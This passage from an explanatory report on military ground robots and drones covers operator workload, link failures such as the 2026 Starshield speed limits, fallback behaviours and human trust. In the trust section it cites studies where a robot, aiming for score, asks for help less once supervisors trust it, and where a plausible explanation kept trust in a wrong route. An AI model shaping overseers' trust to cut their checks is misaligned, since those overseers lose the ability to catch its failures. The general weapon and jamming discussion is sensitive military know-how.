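| Robotic Combat Vehicle trial at Fort Irwin | 2 | 5 soldiers in the vehicle that followed them |
| CSIRO search experiment | 3 or 4 | 1 operator, plus staff following every robot |
| Northrop Grumman in OFFSET | 174 | 1 operator and 12 or 13 others |
| Raytheon BBN's team in OFFSET | Up to 140 physical robots | 1 or 2 commanders, plus a leader, technicians and safety and battery crews |

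Adams and colleagues describe the support crews but do not count them. Some of these people were there because the exercise was a test, and an army might need fewer safety spotters in combat. But someone would still have to change batteries, repair sensors and collect broken robots, and at the front those people would be in danger.

Large swarms have so far required fewer people per robot than armed ground vehicles. This comparison unfairly favors the swarms, because OFFSET's robots were small and cheap, and losing a few did not end the mission.

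### Four cooperating ground vehicles at Fort Knox

In mid-October 2026, DARPA tested four autonomous ground vehicles as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the vehicles crossed rolling terrain, looked for enemy forces, and detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. A human operator had to approve every engagement.

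The test resembles the work of a ground unit more closely than OFFSET's use of small robot swarms in a mock town. It does not show that one person can run four such vehicles, because approving engagements is only part of the job. Someone other than the operator who approves a shot may free a stuck vehicle, and a safety crew may handle problems that soldiers would have to handle in combat.

Requests for approval can also form a queue. Vehicles that search together are likely to find the same enemy at about the same time, so their requests will tend to arrive together. If all four need approval at once and each decision takes 30 seconds, the last vehicle waits 90 seconds before the operator considers its request. The operator may then feel pressure to approve requests without checking them properly.

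At Fort Knox, vehicles needed the operator's approval to fire, whereas in the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the computer fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. A busy operator delays a vehicle that needs approval and may leave it exposed to enemy fire. If the operator has only a veto, the vehicle fires on time even if nobody has looked at the target, so it could attack the wrong one. Giving each operator more vehicles makes both problems worse.

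## What the robot does when it loses its operator

An operator can rescue a robot remotely only while the link works. When the link fails, the robot carries out a fallback behavior that someone chose before the mission, without knowing where or why it would fail.

### How links fail

A ground robot's radio works best when nothing stands between its antenna and the operator's. Over smooth ground, the curve of the Earth limits this line of sight to about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in meters. With the robot's antenna at 1 meter and the operator's on a 4-meter mast, the limit is about 12 kilometers. Real links are usually much shorter, as the Army found with its combat vehicles at Fort Irwin.

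A drone carrying a relay at 100 meters could in theory reach the same robot from 45 kilometers away. But the enemy can break the link by shooting down the drone, and the drone's battery limits how long the link lasts.

Jamming covers the operator's signal with noise on the same frequency. A stronger transmitter can sometimes overcome it, but also makes the operator easier to locate. A fiber-optic cable avoids both problems, but RAND points out that rough ground alone can sever it. The robot then needs a second kind of link, or someone has to go to it.

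A satellite link gets around hills and works at almost any distance, but the delay depends on the satellite's height. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometers above the equator, and back down. The operator sees an obstacle that much late, and the steering command takes another quarter of a second to reach the robot. A robot moving at 20 kilometers per hour covers nearly 3 meters in that half second. Starlink's satellites fly much lower, so distance adds very little delay.

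| Link | What can break it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Jamming, hills, trees, bad weather | Short range, and the enemy can locate the transmitter |
| Radio through a relay drone | Jamming, loss of the drone | A second vehicle to fly and protect |
| Fiber-optic cable | Shrapnel, rough ground, other vehicles | Range limited to the length of the cable |
| Low-orbit satellite | Jamming, blocked sky, the provider's decisions | Dependence on an outside company or government |
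| Geostationary satellite | Jamming, blocked sky, the provider's decisions | About half a second of delay |

Changing satellite provider is difficult. Janovsky (2026) judges in *The Starshield Debacle Is a Wake-Up Call for Europe* that Europe's OneWeb, with about 650 active satellites in low orbit, can't yet replace the American service, and the European Union's planned IRIS² network is still years away. Enemy attacks can also disrupt service, as can the provider's own policy. Janovsky recalls that Russia crippled the Viasat satellite service that the Ukrainian government had relied on before the full-scale invasion.

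### The Starshield restrictions of October 2026

On the night of October 13–14, 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose their connection to Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink. The armed forces had received no warning. *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that moving terminals dropped out at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometers per hour, depending on the vehicle and the unit.

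The satellites and stationary terminals still worked. Marszałkowski (2026), in *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX*, stresses that the limit applied to terminals in motion and was not a general shutdown. A drone that lost its link could still navigate by satellite positioning or its own motion sensors, but its operator could no longer see through its camera or change its orders.

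At least three units reported losing their Starlink connection at 75 kilometers per hour on October 14, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, told Militarnyi that a limit averaging just over 70 kilometers per hour already existed, following an earlier effort to stop Russian forces from using Starlink. Ukrainian military users had special accounts that exempted them. If the exemption stopped working, the limit would suddenly apply to them, which could explain the lost connections. Lyukov suspected political pressure but did not rule out a software fault.

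According to Militarnyi, the speed threshold rose back to 160 kilometers per hour on October 15, so slower drones could operate normally again but fast ones still lost their link. Ukraine's defense ministry did not report a full recovery until October 24, when it recorded stable connections above 400 kilometers per hour, according to Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026). Many accounts describe the outage as lasting a day because a source in the ministry said on October 15 that Starshield was working again on the move, a statement that Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine’s military fully resumes* (2026) relayed.

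The trouble came back in November, when a Ukrainian official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of a new speed limit. SpaceX said nothing had changed (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). By November 27, military sources were saying the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory and was causing heavy losses of strike drones there (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). The two sides still disagreed about the cause in early December.

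### Which robots lost their link

The restrictions affected fast aircraft most. Medium-range strike drones have to reach high speed at launch, so some could not take off with an unstable link. NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026) reports that frontline operators of small first-person-view quadcopters noticed no difference, because those drones do not use satellites.

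Pilots in the 7th Corps lost the link to their drones for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometers per hour. The drones kept flying, and each covered 300 to 670 meters with nobody in control. A gap that long may be tolerable on the way to a target, but it makes a drone useless for intercepting a Russian jet-powered drone at about 400 kilometers per hour, because the target moves one to two kilometers in that time.

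No ground robot was reported to have lost its link in October, and probably few did, because they move too slowly. Even the 36.5-kilometer evacuation run averaged about 16 kilometers per hour, far below the lowest reported thresholds of around 60 to 70. A remotely driven Humvee on a good road might have been fast enough to lose its link. Ukrainian sources said the restrictions complicated logistics. Katkov, a defense expert interviewed by NV, connected this to automated cargo drones, and Ravid also mentions drones sending supplies to soldiers, but neither identifies a ground vehicle.

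Their slow speed would not protect ground robots if a provider cut off service altogether. Forterra's Lancers, for example, also carry Starlink antennas.

The 7th Corps cancelled some missions. Flying slower kept the link alive but made drones easier for Russian air defenses to hit. An officer of the Azov brigade told NV that some tasks had slowed slightly and that the unit was working around the problem. A commander of medium-range strikes, however, told Politico that all operations were on hold. Some of his unit's drones relied on a single Starlink-equipped drone to relay signals to them, so one lost connection could disable a whole group.

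Another commander lost drones worth more than $1 million when their video feeds stopped on the way to their targets, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, which relays a New York Times report. The different outcomes for these units probably depended more on how many other communication links they had than on how well they flew.

At least one manufacturer, the maker of the Sting interceptor, began to reconsider its plans for an air-launched version, and its spokesman pointed to interest in the European provider Eutelsat (Vivdych, 2026, *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors*).

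### Competing accounts of who was responsible

SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield and that any limits on it are up to the military and ultimately the president. The White House denied involvement through an unnamed official quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026), and President Trump later denied it too. Reuters cited two US officials who said the order came from inside the White House, while the Wall Street Journal's reporting pointed to Musk. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky called the restriction planned. Ukraine had driven Starshield-connected vehicles into other parts of Europe, where they worked normally at speed, which suggests that the limit depended on location but does not show who set it.

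*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that in November Zelensky said SpaceX had attributed the new problems to "some kind of technical issue", an explanation Ukraine rejected. For someone choosing a robot's fallback, the lack of warning matters more than the dispute.

### Matching the fallback to the cause

The same fallback can restore one kind of link and do nothing for another.

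| Cause of the loss | Waiting | Going back to the last good signal | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill or trees | No help | Usually restores the link | May restore it on the far side |
| Local jamming | Helps if the jamming stops | May restore the link | May take the robot closer to the jammer |
| Cut cable | No help | No help | No help |
| Satellite service failure | Helps if service returns | No help | No help |
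| Speed restriction | Restores the link once the robot stops | Restores it if the robot drives slowly | Keeps the link down unless the robot slows |

A robot can sometimes infer why it lost contact with its operator. The radio signal usually fades when the robot moves behind a hill, whereas jamming raises the noise level. A severed cable cuts the link at once, but so does a shell hitting the operator's station. Because the robot will often misjudge the cause, it makes sense to give it a sequence of fallbacks, each with a time limit.

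The first time limit should allow for short interruptions. Suppose nine dropouts in ten end within 30 seconds. A ground robot that turns back as soon as it loses its signal will make nine unnecessary retreats for each useful one. Waiting 30 seconds avoids them but keeps the robot in view of the enemy for that much longer. A fixed-wing drone can't stop and wait, but it can hold its course or circle.

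### Six fallbacks and their hazards

Stopping is the simplest fallback and often the best for a slow robot on a quiet track. It keeps the robot from driving into a river, and the operator knows roughly where to look for it. But a stopped robot can block the only road to a position, and the enemy can destroy or capture it along with its cargo. It may also roll if it stops on a slope, and a boat drifts when its engine is off.

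The risk to a stopped robot depends heavily on how long it stays stopped. If the enemy has a 2 percent chance per minute of finding and hitting a stationary robot, the chance of a hit is less than 1 percent during a 20-second outage but about 70 percent during an hour's wait for a recovery team.

Retreating to where the link last worked suits a robot that has just driven behind a ridge, because the distance is short and the robot has already crossed the ground safely. The long-range planner averaged one intervention every 876 meters in the Texas trials. At that rate, a robot would have an 89 percent chance of retreating 100 meters without help, and perhaps a better chance on familiar ground. Turning around is risky on a narrow bank or in a minefield with a single cleared lane, where reversing along the same tracks would be safer.

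Returning all the way to base takes the robot out of danger if the route behind it is still open, but it abandons any delivery in progress. A robot carrying a casualty back is already heading to base, so returning doesn't change its mission. On the outward leg, a return could leave soldiers without water because of a fault that would have cleared in five minutes. An enemy drone can also follow the robot back and find its operator. If a network failure affects a whole unit, all its robots may turn back at once and meet on the same track.

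Loitering means circling or holding a position near where the link failed. It suits aircraft, which can't stop, and boats that can hold their position against the current. Energy limits how long a vehicle can loiter. A drone with 20 minutes of battery left that is 12 minutes from home can loiter for at most 8 minutes, and less if it has to fly home into the wind. An aircraft flying a predictable circle is an easy target, and several aircraft waiting in the same place need to fly at different heights.

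Continuing the mission is the only one of these fallbacks in which the original robot still delivers its load. It is reasonable when the remaining route is short and the software has handled similar ground well, or when stopping would be deadly. The risk grows quickly with distance. At the intervention rate in the Texas trials, a robot would have only a 10 percent chance of driving two kilometers without needing help, and it would have no operator to help it. That estimate rests on only two interventions, so the real chance on a particular track could be much higher or lower.

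An enemy can also exploit a robot that keeps going without its operator. In May 2026, Lithuania described how Russia was steering Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, according to *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026). False satellite positioning signals can divert a drone that is following planned coordinates. An operator watching the video might notice the wrong coastline, but only while the link works.

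A second robot may relay the operator's commands to the first, if its own link still works, or it may take over the task. If it takes over, it needs to know what the first robot has already done, or it will deliver a load twice or drive past a casualty. The first robot must also not resume the task when its link comes back. Neither option helps much when both robots depend on the same satellite service.

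A unit can vary the fallback along the route. On the Lava regiment's supply run, the operator could set a different speed for each section, and a fallback for each section would work the same way. The robot might stop on a wide verge but continue to the far side of a bridge before it stops. The operator has to remember these settings. Someone who expects the robot to be waiting at the ridge, when it has set off for home, may send soldiers forward unnecessarily to recover it.

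### The Navy's drone boats

US Navy tests off California in 2025 showed how an automatic stop can create new dangers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that, during a May test, more than a dozen drone boats using software from Anduril, a defense technology company, rejected their operators' commands and automatically idled. The fallback worked as intended, and no boat ran off on its own. But the boats without power were a hazard to other vessels, and people had to tow them back to shore. Sailors involved warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. Anduril replied that such problems are a normal part of developing weapons and did not reveal a fundamental flaw.

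Towing works well for one boat but not for a dozen. If two support boats each take an hour to bring in one drone boat, recovering 12 takes six hours. In a one-knot current, the last pair would drift more than 9 kilometers before anyone reached them.

The collision that Reuters reported in August 2025 happened in July, during another test. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. One had stalled, and the other struck its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The stall was a fault, not a planned fallback, but a boat that stops on purpose can be hit in the same way. A stopped robot is safe from collision only if everything moving nearby can detect and steer around it, or if someone stops the others too.

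The engineers could have reduced that risk in at least two ways. A stalled boat can broadcast its position on a separate, simple radio that doesn't depend on the driving software. The people running the test can also keep every other boat at a distance until they deal with the stalled one. The second measure is more dependable, since the fault that stops a boat may also cut its power.

Recovery can also go wrong. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat accelerated while under tow and threw the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers pulled the captain out. Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the collision. The Pentagon office that had bought the technology paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris defended its product's safety.

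A recovery crew therefore needs more protection than a command to idle. Before anyone attaches a rope to the boat, its drive needs to be disconnected or shut off with a physical switch that software can't override. A ground robot needs the same protection before soldiers kneel beside its tracks.

### Choosing where to fail

In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) plan a household robot's movements so that a failure at any moment would do little damage, whereas a fallback begins after something has gone wrong. In one example, a robot carrying a bottle of hot water down a hallway holds it on the side away from a person, in case it drops the bottle.

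The planner calculates the impact of a failure as P × S, where P is the probability that a failure at that moment harms a particular person or object and S is the severity of the harm. At each step, it adds up the impacts for everything nearby, multiplies the total by a weight w, and adds the cost of moving. It then chooses the path with the lowest sum.

The method also applies to a supply robot with a weak communication link. Suppose the short route takes 10 minutes, four of them in a sunken lane, and the long route takes 14 minutes and avoids the lane. A robot that stops in the lane has a 50 percent chance of holding up the trucks behind it. The unit considers such a holdup as bad as 40 extra minutes of driving, so each minute in the lane has an impact of 0.5 × 40 = 20.

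short route = 10 + 4 × 20 × w = 10 + 80w

long route = 14

The two routes are equally good when w is 0.05. Since both quantities are in minutes, w here is the chance that the robot loses its link and stops in any given minute. The long route is better if that chance is above 5 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately leave out the probability of failure because they assume that failures are inevitable and cannot be detected in advance. This assumption is sensible for a motor that breaks without warning, but an army can better anticipate link failures because it often knows which valleys have poor reception and where the enemy has been jamming.

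The researchers also built FailBench, a simulator that introduces faults such as a dead motor, a noisy sensor or a weak grip, then records what the robot touches and how hard. Contact is a reasonable measure of damage in a kitchen, but it would miss much of what matters to a military unit, such as a robot that stops in the middle of an evacuation route without hitting anything, or one that the enemy tows away.

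### Why a weapon needs a different fallback

A unit has to decide separately what an armed robot's vehicle and weapon should do when the robot loses its link to the operator. Driving on mostly endangers the robot, its cargo and whatever is in its path, and in many places the robot can reduce that danger by slowing down. If it keeps choosing targets and firing, it can kill people whom the operator would have spared.

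The information behind the two actions also goes out of date at different rates. A ditch on the map will probably still be there in half an hour, but a trench that held enemy soldiers may by then hold friendly troops, prisoners or wounded. If the situation around a target changes once every 30 minutes on average, the chance that an operator's last look is still accurate is 97 percent after one minute, 72 percent after ten and 37 percent after 30. Better recognition software helps only if it can detect the change, and a robot that has lost its link still can't receive an order to cease fire.

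When the link fails, a sensible default is for the weapon to stop firing while the vehicle follows its own fallback, such as driving home. Stopping the vehicle where it is would be a poor choice because the enemy could capture a loaded machine gun.

Holding fire also puts soldiers at risk, because those who rely on an armed robot to help hold a position lose its protection when the link drops. The enemy could exploit this by jamming the link just before an attack. A second link or a crewed weapon covering the same ground would reduce the danger without leaving the robot to choose whom to shoot.

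Munitions already in flight need a different rule because they can't stop. If a strike drone loses its video three seconds before hitting a vehicle that its operator selected, continuing carries out a decision a person has just made, while turning away might bring it down on something nobody has looked at. If the link fails 20 minutes before impact, the operator's decision may be out of date by the time the drone arrives. Searching for a replacement target would be a new decision. US military policy also makes this distinction. The fallback for a strike drone therefore has to depend on both how long ago a person approved the target and where the drone can safely come down.

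## Choosing the level of autonomy and designing the supervision

A fallback only covers what happens after the link fails. Before the mission, the unit also has to decide which parts of the route the software should drive and which the operator should. That decision depends on how well each handles each part and how often the link works.

### A mission with ten legs

Suppose a supply robot's route has ten legs. Eight are easy stretches of dry track, and two, a ford and a cratered road, are hard. The software completes 99 percent of easy legs and 85 percent of hard ones. An operator steering by hand completes 98 percent of easy legs and 95 percent of hard ones. The link to the operator works on 90 percent of legs, and if the operator is steering the whole way, losing it ends the mission.

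Multiplying the chances for each leg, as for any series of independent steps, gives the chance of completing the mission:

operator throughout = 0.98⁸ × 0.95² × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 27%

software throughout = 0.99⁸ × 0.85² ≈ 67%

The unit can also combine software and operator control. The software drives the easy legs, and the operator drives the hard ones if the link is working. If it isn't, the software drives those too. The chance of completing a hard leg is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 94 percent.

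mix = 0.99⁸ × 0.94² ≈ 82%

| Who drives | Link works on 90% of legs | Perfect link |
|---|---|---|
| Operator throughout | 27% | 77% |
| Software throughout | 67% | 67% |
| Software on easy legs, operator on hard ones when possible | 82% | 83% |

The poor link sharply lowers the success rate of teleoperation because the operator needs it to work on ten legs in a row. To match the software, the operator would need a link that worked on 98.6 percent of legs. The poor link barely affects the mix, but only because the software can drive a hard leg when the operator can't. If losing the link on a hard leg ended the mission, the mix would also succeed about 67 percent of the time, and the operator's skill would add almost nothing.

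Too much trust can do the same damage. Suppose the easy legs come first and the robot completes all eight, so the operator decides it doesn't need help and lets it drive the hard legs too. If the operator does this on every mission, the mix becomes full autonomy and the success rate falls from 82 to 67 percent.

Eight successes are poor evidence of reliability even on easy legs, because a robot that completed only 85 percent of them would still complete eight in a row 27 percent of the time. An accurate average can also mislead. The software completes 96 percent of legs over the whole route, and the operator completes 95 percent of the hard ones. Someone who compared those two numbers would leave the ford to the software, although the operator's success rate there is ten percentage points higher.

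An operator with too little trust might steer every leg where the link works and leave the rest to the software. This approach would succeed 76 percent of the time. Over-trust lowers the success rate more than under-trust does in this example because the software and the operator differ by ten points on a hard leg but only one on an easy leg.

### Planning around the hard legs

The best plan sets the level of autonomy separately for each leg of the mission. When the link is poor, using any single level for the whole mission is at least 15 points worse.

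The unit can also simplify the mission by detouring around the ford. With the mix, a hard leg such as the ford succeeds 94 percent of the time, and so do six easy legs in a row, so a detour of up to six easy legs is at least as likely to succeed as crossing the ford. If no operator is available, the detour could be as long as 16 easy legs. This calculation does not include the extra time in view of enemy drones, which could easily reverse the choice.

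A decision point is a place where the robot pauses so that the operator can take over, let the software continue, order a detour or turn the robot back. It should be where the link is good, which is often not at the hard leg, because fords lie in low ground where the link tends to be weaker. If the link worked on only half of the hard legs, the mix would succeed 75 percent of the time. A pause on the last rise before the ford would let the operator check the water and order the detour if the river is high. If the crossing must go ahead, the unit could launch a relay drone before the robot drives down to the bank.

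Some robots will fail anyway, so the unit should plan physical recovery before each mission. About 18 missions in 100 fail with the mix. If the hard legs come last, 11 of those 18 fail on them, so a recovery crew should wait near the ford, not at the base. If the crew could free half of the robots that failed on hard legs in time to continue, the success rate would rise from 82 to 87 percent. The unit should also decide beforehand when the crew will abandon the robot, because people who can see a stuck vehicle full of supplies may take more risk to save it than they would have agreed to earlier.

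### Robots that forecast their own success

Choosing the best plan for the ten legs requires knowing that the software completes only 85 percent of the hard ones. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether a robot could provide that kind of information itself. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could steer the robot themselves or let it drive, and could switch at any time. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself.

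Before a task, the software simulated it 100 times and compared the good outcomes with the bad ones. It then displayed one of five confidence levels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants instead saw a randomly chosen level. All participants also did some tasks with no confidence level displayed.

People failed significantly less often with real forecasts than with none, partly because they aborted more tasks. The payment rules made aborting attractive, since people lost all 5 bonus points for failing a task, 3 for aborting it, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. On a grid about 30 squares long, steering by hand the whole way could lose them as many points as aborting. A unit with soldiers waiting for water would weigh an aborted mission differently.

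Participants steered more after an unfavorable forecast and less after a favorable one, and they tended to do so whether or not the forecast was accurate. A unit would want this response to an accurate forecast, but an inaccurate one can create over-trust in someone who would otherwise have been careful.

The danger is greater outdoors, where the map may not match the terrain. In the experiment, the software ran its simulations on the same layout of craters and debris that the robot then had to cross. A real robot whose map shows a shallow ford would simulate 100 easy crossings and display high confidence, even if the river had risen overnight. Conlon and colleagues also warn that a forecast made before a long task can become outdated. On the ten-leg mission, a new forecast at each decision point, using the latest camera view of the water, would be more useful than one made in the yard.

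### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also request help on a particular task. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) used a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either asked its human supervisor to steer the arm or tried by itself, in which case the supervisor could interrupt. When it tried without interruption, it succeeded with 97 percent of easy objects and 75 percent of hard ones, which had obstacles in the way.

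The score was 3 points if the robot succeeded, 1 if it asked for help, 0 if the supervisor interrupted it and −4 if it failed. The researchers used data from 33 people to estimate how trust affected interruptions. With hard objects, supervisors with high trust let the robot try 94 percent of the time, and those with low trust only 43 percent. The researchers then programmed the robot to ask for help only with hard objects, and only when it estimated less than a 73 percent chance that the supervisor's trust was high.

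Another 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the one that didn't.

The scoring explains the robot's behavior. If nobody interrupts, trying a hard object is worth an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, slightly more than the 1 point for asking for help. If a supervisor with low trust lets the robot try only 43 percent of the time, trying is worth about half a point, so the robot asks when it expects an interruption. Once the supervisor trusts it, it stops asking, although it still fails with a quarter of hard objects. An operator who trusts the robot too much would therefore get the fewest requests for help.

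That might be acceptable for groceries. In the experiment, a success earned 3 points and a failure lost 4. If a failure lost more than 5, asking would score better than trying on every hard object, even with a supervisor who never interrupted. Losing a robot in a river is usually a much bigger loss, relative to the value of one delivery, than a failure was in the experiment.

Mangalindan and colleagues did not test a robot that asked for help with every hard object. At the stated success rates, such a robot would have averaged about 76 points, midway between the two medians. This would still be the safer design for a supply robot, because it would ask for help based on the terrain rather than on an estimate of the operator's trust.

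Asking for help might also raise trust by making the robot seem careful, but the evidence is weak. The researchers estimated a 13 percent chance that a request for help with a hard object would turn low trust into high trust, with an error of 17 percentage points.

### Robots that explain a change of plan

When a robot leaves its planned route, the operator has to work out whether it has found a better way or made a mistake. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an explanation helps. The study was led from the Dutch research organization TNO. Its 82 participants, mostly students, went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot and had to reach a supply drop on time while counting barrels that might hold bombs.

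In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. During the mission, it turned off early and headed for the riverbed. Half of the participants heard it announce that it was taking a faster route because the river had dried up, and the rest heard no announcement.

Trust fell after the silent turn but held steady after the explained one. The groups' trust ratings differed by 1.2 points on a 7-point scale. The spoken updates did not increase participants' workload or make them worse at counting barrels.

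For about half of the participants in each group, the riverbed turned out to be quicksand and the mission failed. Until they learned this, those who had heard the explanation trusted the robot about as much as participants whose robot was right. A plausible reason had maintained their trust in a robot that was wrong, and they had no way to check the explanation. An operator could check it if the robot also sent a time-stamped picture of the riverbed.

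The study measured trust, not reliance, because participants had to follow the robot whatever they thought of it. The robot that explained its turn also spoke throughout the mission, so its voice may have contributed to the result, although the spoken updates made no difference during training. For real missions, Kox and colleagues favor having the robot ask permission before it departs from the plan, or having the team agree beforehand on conditions for doing so. Asking permission requires a working communication link, so a supply robot would also need the agreed conditions in case the link fails.

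### Managing trust before, during and after a mission

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) combines several of these tools into one scheme, which nobody has yet tested as a whole. Before the mission, the team surveys its members' trust in the robot, trains them on how it makes decisions and where it may fail, and writes down what will raise or lower the robot's level of autonomy. For example, an unreliable drone flying near civilians should drop to a lower level, while a slow rover mapping an empty building might keep full autonomy. During the mission, software estimates people's trust from their behavior. Afterward, the team compares those estimates with what happened and simulates what might have happened if the team had acted differently.

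It is more sensible to aim for enough trust for the task than for as much trust as possible. If trust is too low for a task, the team can try to raise it or give a person more control so that the task requires less trust. On the ten-leg mission, the operator steers at the ford while the link works, and so doesn't have to trust the software there.

The estimates made during the mission are the weakest part of the scheme. Webb and Hunt treat more frequent overrides and closer monitoring as possible signs of falling trust, which the robot could then try to repair, perhaps with an apology or an explanation. But an operator who keeps overriding the robot at fords may be right to do so, and in that case a robot that persuades the operator to stop has created over-trust. Treating fewer interventions as a sign of rising trust is just as risky, because an operator may also intervene less when overloaded.

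To reduce excessive trust, the scheme also includes warnings about the robot's limits. These warnings should depend on how often the robot is failing, because that is easier to measure than the operator's state of mind.

In an earlier experiment with 22 people, Webb, Hunt and others found that changes in trust were related to how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. This sign of trust would be useless for an operator ten kilometers away, who sits at a screen and does not move around with the robot.

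### Training that includes failures

Operators can learn where a robot fails only if they see it fail or believe someone who tells them. They see too few failures in ordinary practice missions. On the ten-leg route, the software would get through both hard legs 72 percent of the time. After watching it attempt ten hard legs, one trainee in five would still not have seen a failure. After 20, 96 percent would have seen at least one, and the average trainee would have seen three. An instructor should therefore skip most of the dry track and spend the time at the ford.

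Training can mislead operators about the robot they will supervise. In the experiment by Conlon and colleagues, everyone practiced with a robot that drove well, including those who later got one that chose half its moves at random. The researchers noticed that some participants still let the robot drive after a poor forecast. The practice round may be one reason, though the study could not test this.

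Trainees who see only failures might rely on the robot too little. In the MITPAS experiment, people who started with the worst robot kept driving by hand when they moved on to better ones. After the session at the ford, trainees should also see the robot handle dry track, and the instructor should give them its success rate for each kind of ground. A single figure for the whole route, like the 96 percent average, would hide the differences.

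Some of the failures simulated in training should come without an alarm, because operators often have to notice real ones themselves. Others should interrupt the communications link. An operator who has practiced losing the video feed while steering across a ford will know whether the robot stops, reverses or carries on.

### Tests that count interventions

Success rates for each kind of ground have to come from tests that report more than the number of completed missions. Suppose a manufacturer runs the ten-leg route 100 times with a perfect link and an operator on the hard legs. About 83 missions succeed, and the operator takes over between 180 and 195 times, depending on where the hard legs fall in the route. If the report gives only the successes, a unit might send the robot out without an operator and complete 67 of 100 missions.

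Conlon and colleagues used a simple measure of who did the driving:

control proportion = (robot's actions − operator's actions) ÷ (robot's actions + operator's actions)

The measure runs from −1, when the operator does everything, to 1, when the robot does everything. If the ten legs are equally long and the link is perfect, an operator who steers the two hard legs and leaves the other eight to the software scores (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. An operator who steers two easy legs and leaves both hard ones to the software would also score 0.6, but would complete only 65 percent of missions instead of 83. The measure is therefore useful in a test report only if the report gives it separately for each kind of ground.

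The report should also state whether the link was working on each leg and how often someone had to walk out to the robot. A robot that needs ten remote interventions may be more useful at the front than one that has to be towed once.

The software also has to drive some of the hard legs during the test. Measuring a success rate of 85 percent to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 200 attempts. The manufacturer's 100 missions include that many hard legs, but the operator drove every one the robot reached.

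### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012, formally requires autonomous weapons to be tested and their operators to understand them. It does not cover unarmed supply robots. The Federation of American Scientists reported that month that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further human action. The directive aims to make unintended attacks less likely and less harmful, and lists human error, failures in how people and machines interact, and degraded communications among the possible causes.

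The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, expanding it from 15 pages to 24 and adding a flowchart for approvals and a working group to oversee the process. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision imposed no major new limits on development, and an official told the publication that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires realistic tests of hardware and software, including against an enemy who adapts. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Their training must cover the system's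 limits as well as its abilities.

A weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. When the link is down, it can only stop. The 2012 version also explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets by themselves after losing contact.

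These rules may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and ordered the Pentagon to update the directive (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The deadline was early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for clearer definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

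Congress may also intervene. A House committee approved a bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive, and a Senate version contains more detailed rules. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through Congress as uncertain.

US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to use their own judgment. The ten-leg example shows the risk of shorter tests. In a test of only 20 hard legs, software that completes 85 percent of such legs in the long run would complete at least 19 about 18 percent of the time. It would then appear to be as good as the operator, and a unit could use the result to justify leaving the ford to the robot.

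Australian doctrine starts from the commander instead of the weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the commander in this doctrine as having responsibility, authority and accountability. Under mission command, which many Western armies use, the commander sets the purpose of an operation, the general method, the desired result and how much risk subordinates may take. Subordinates then decide how to achieve the result. This doctrine concerns relations between people and is not a weapons policy, so it can't replace the American rules on testing. The dispute is over whether armies should extend the doctrine to machines.

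### Closer control or delegation

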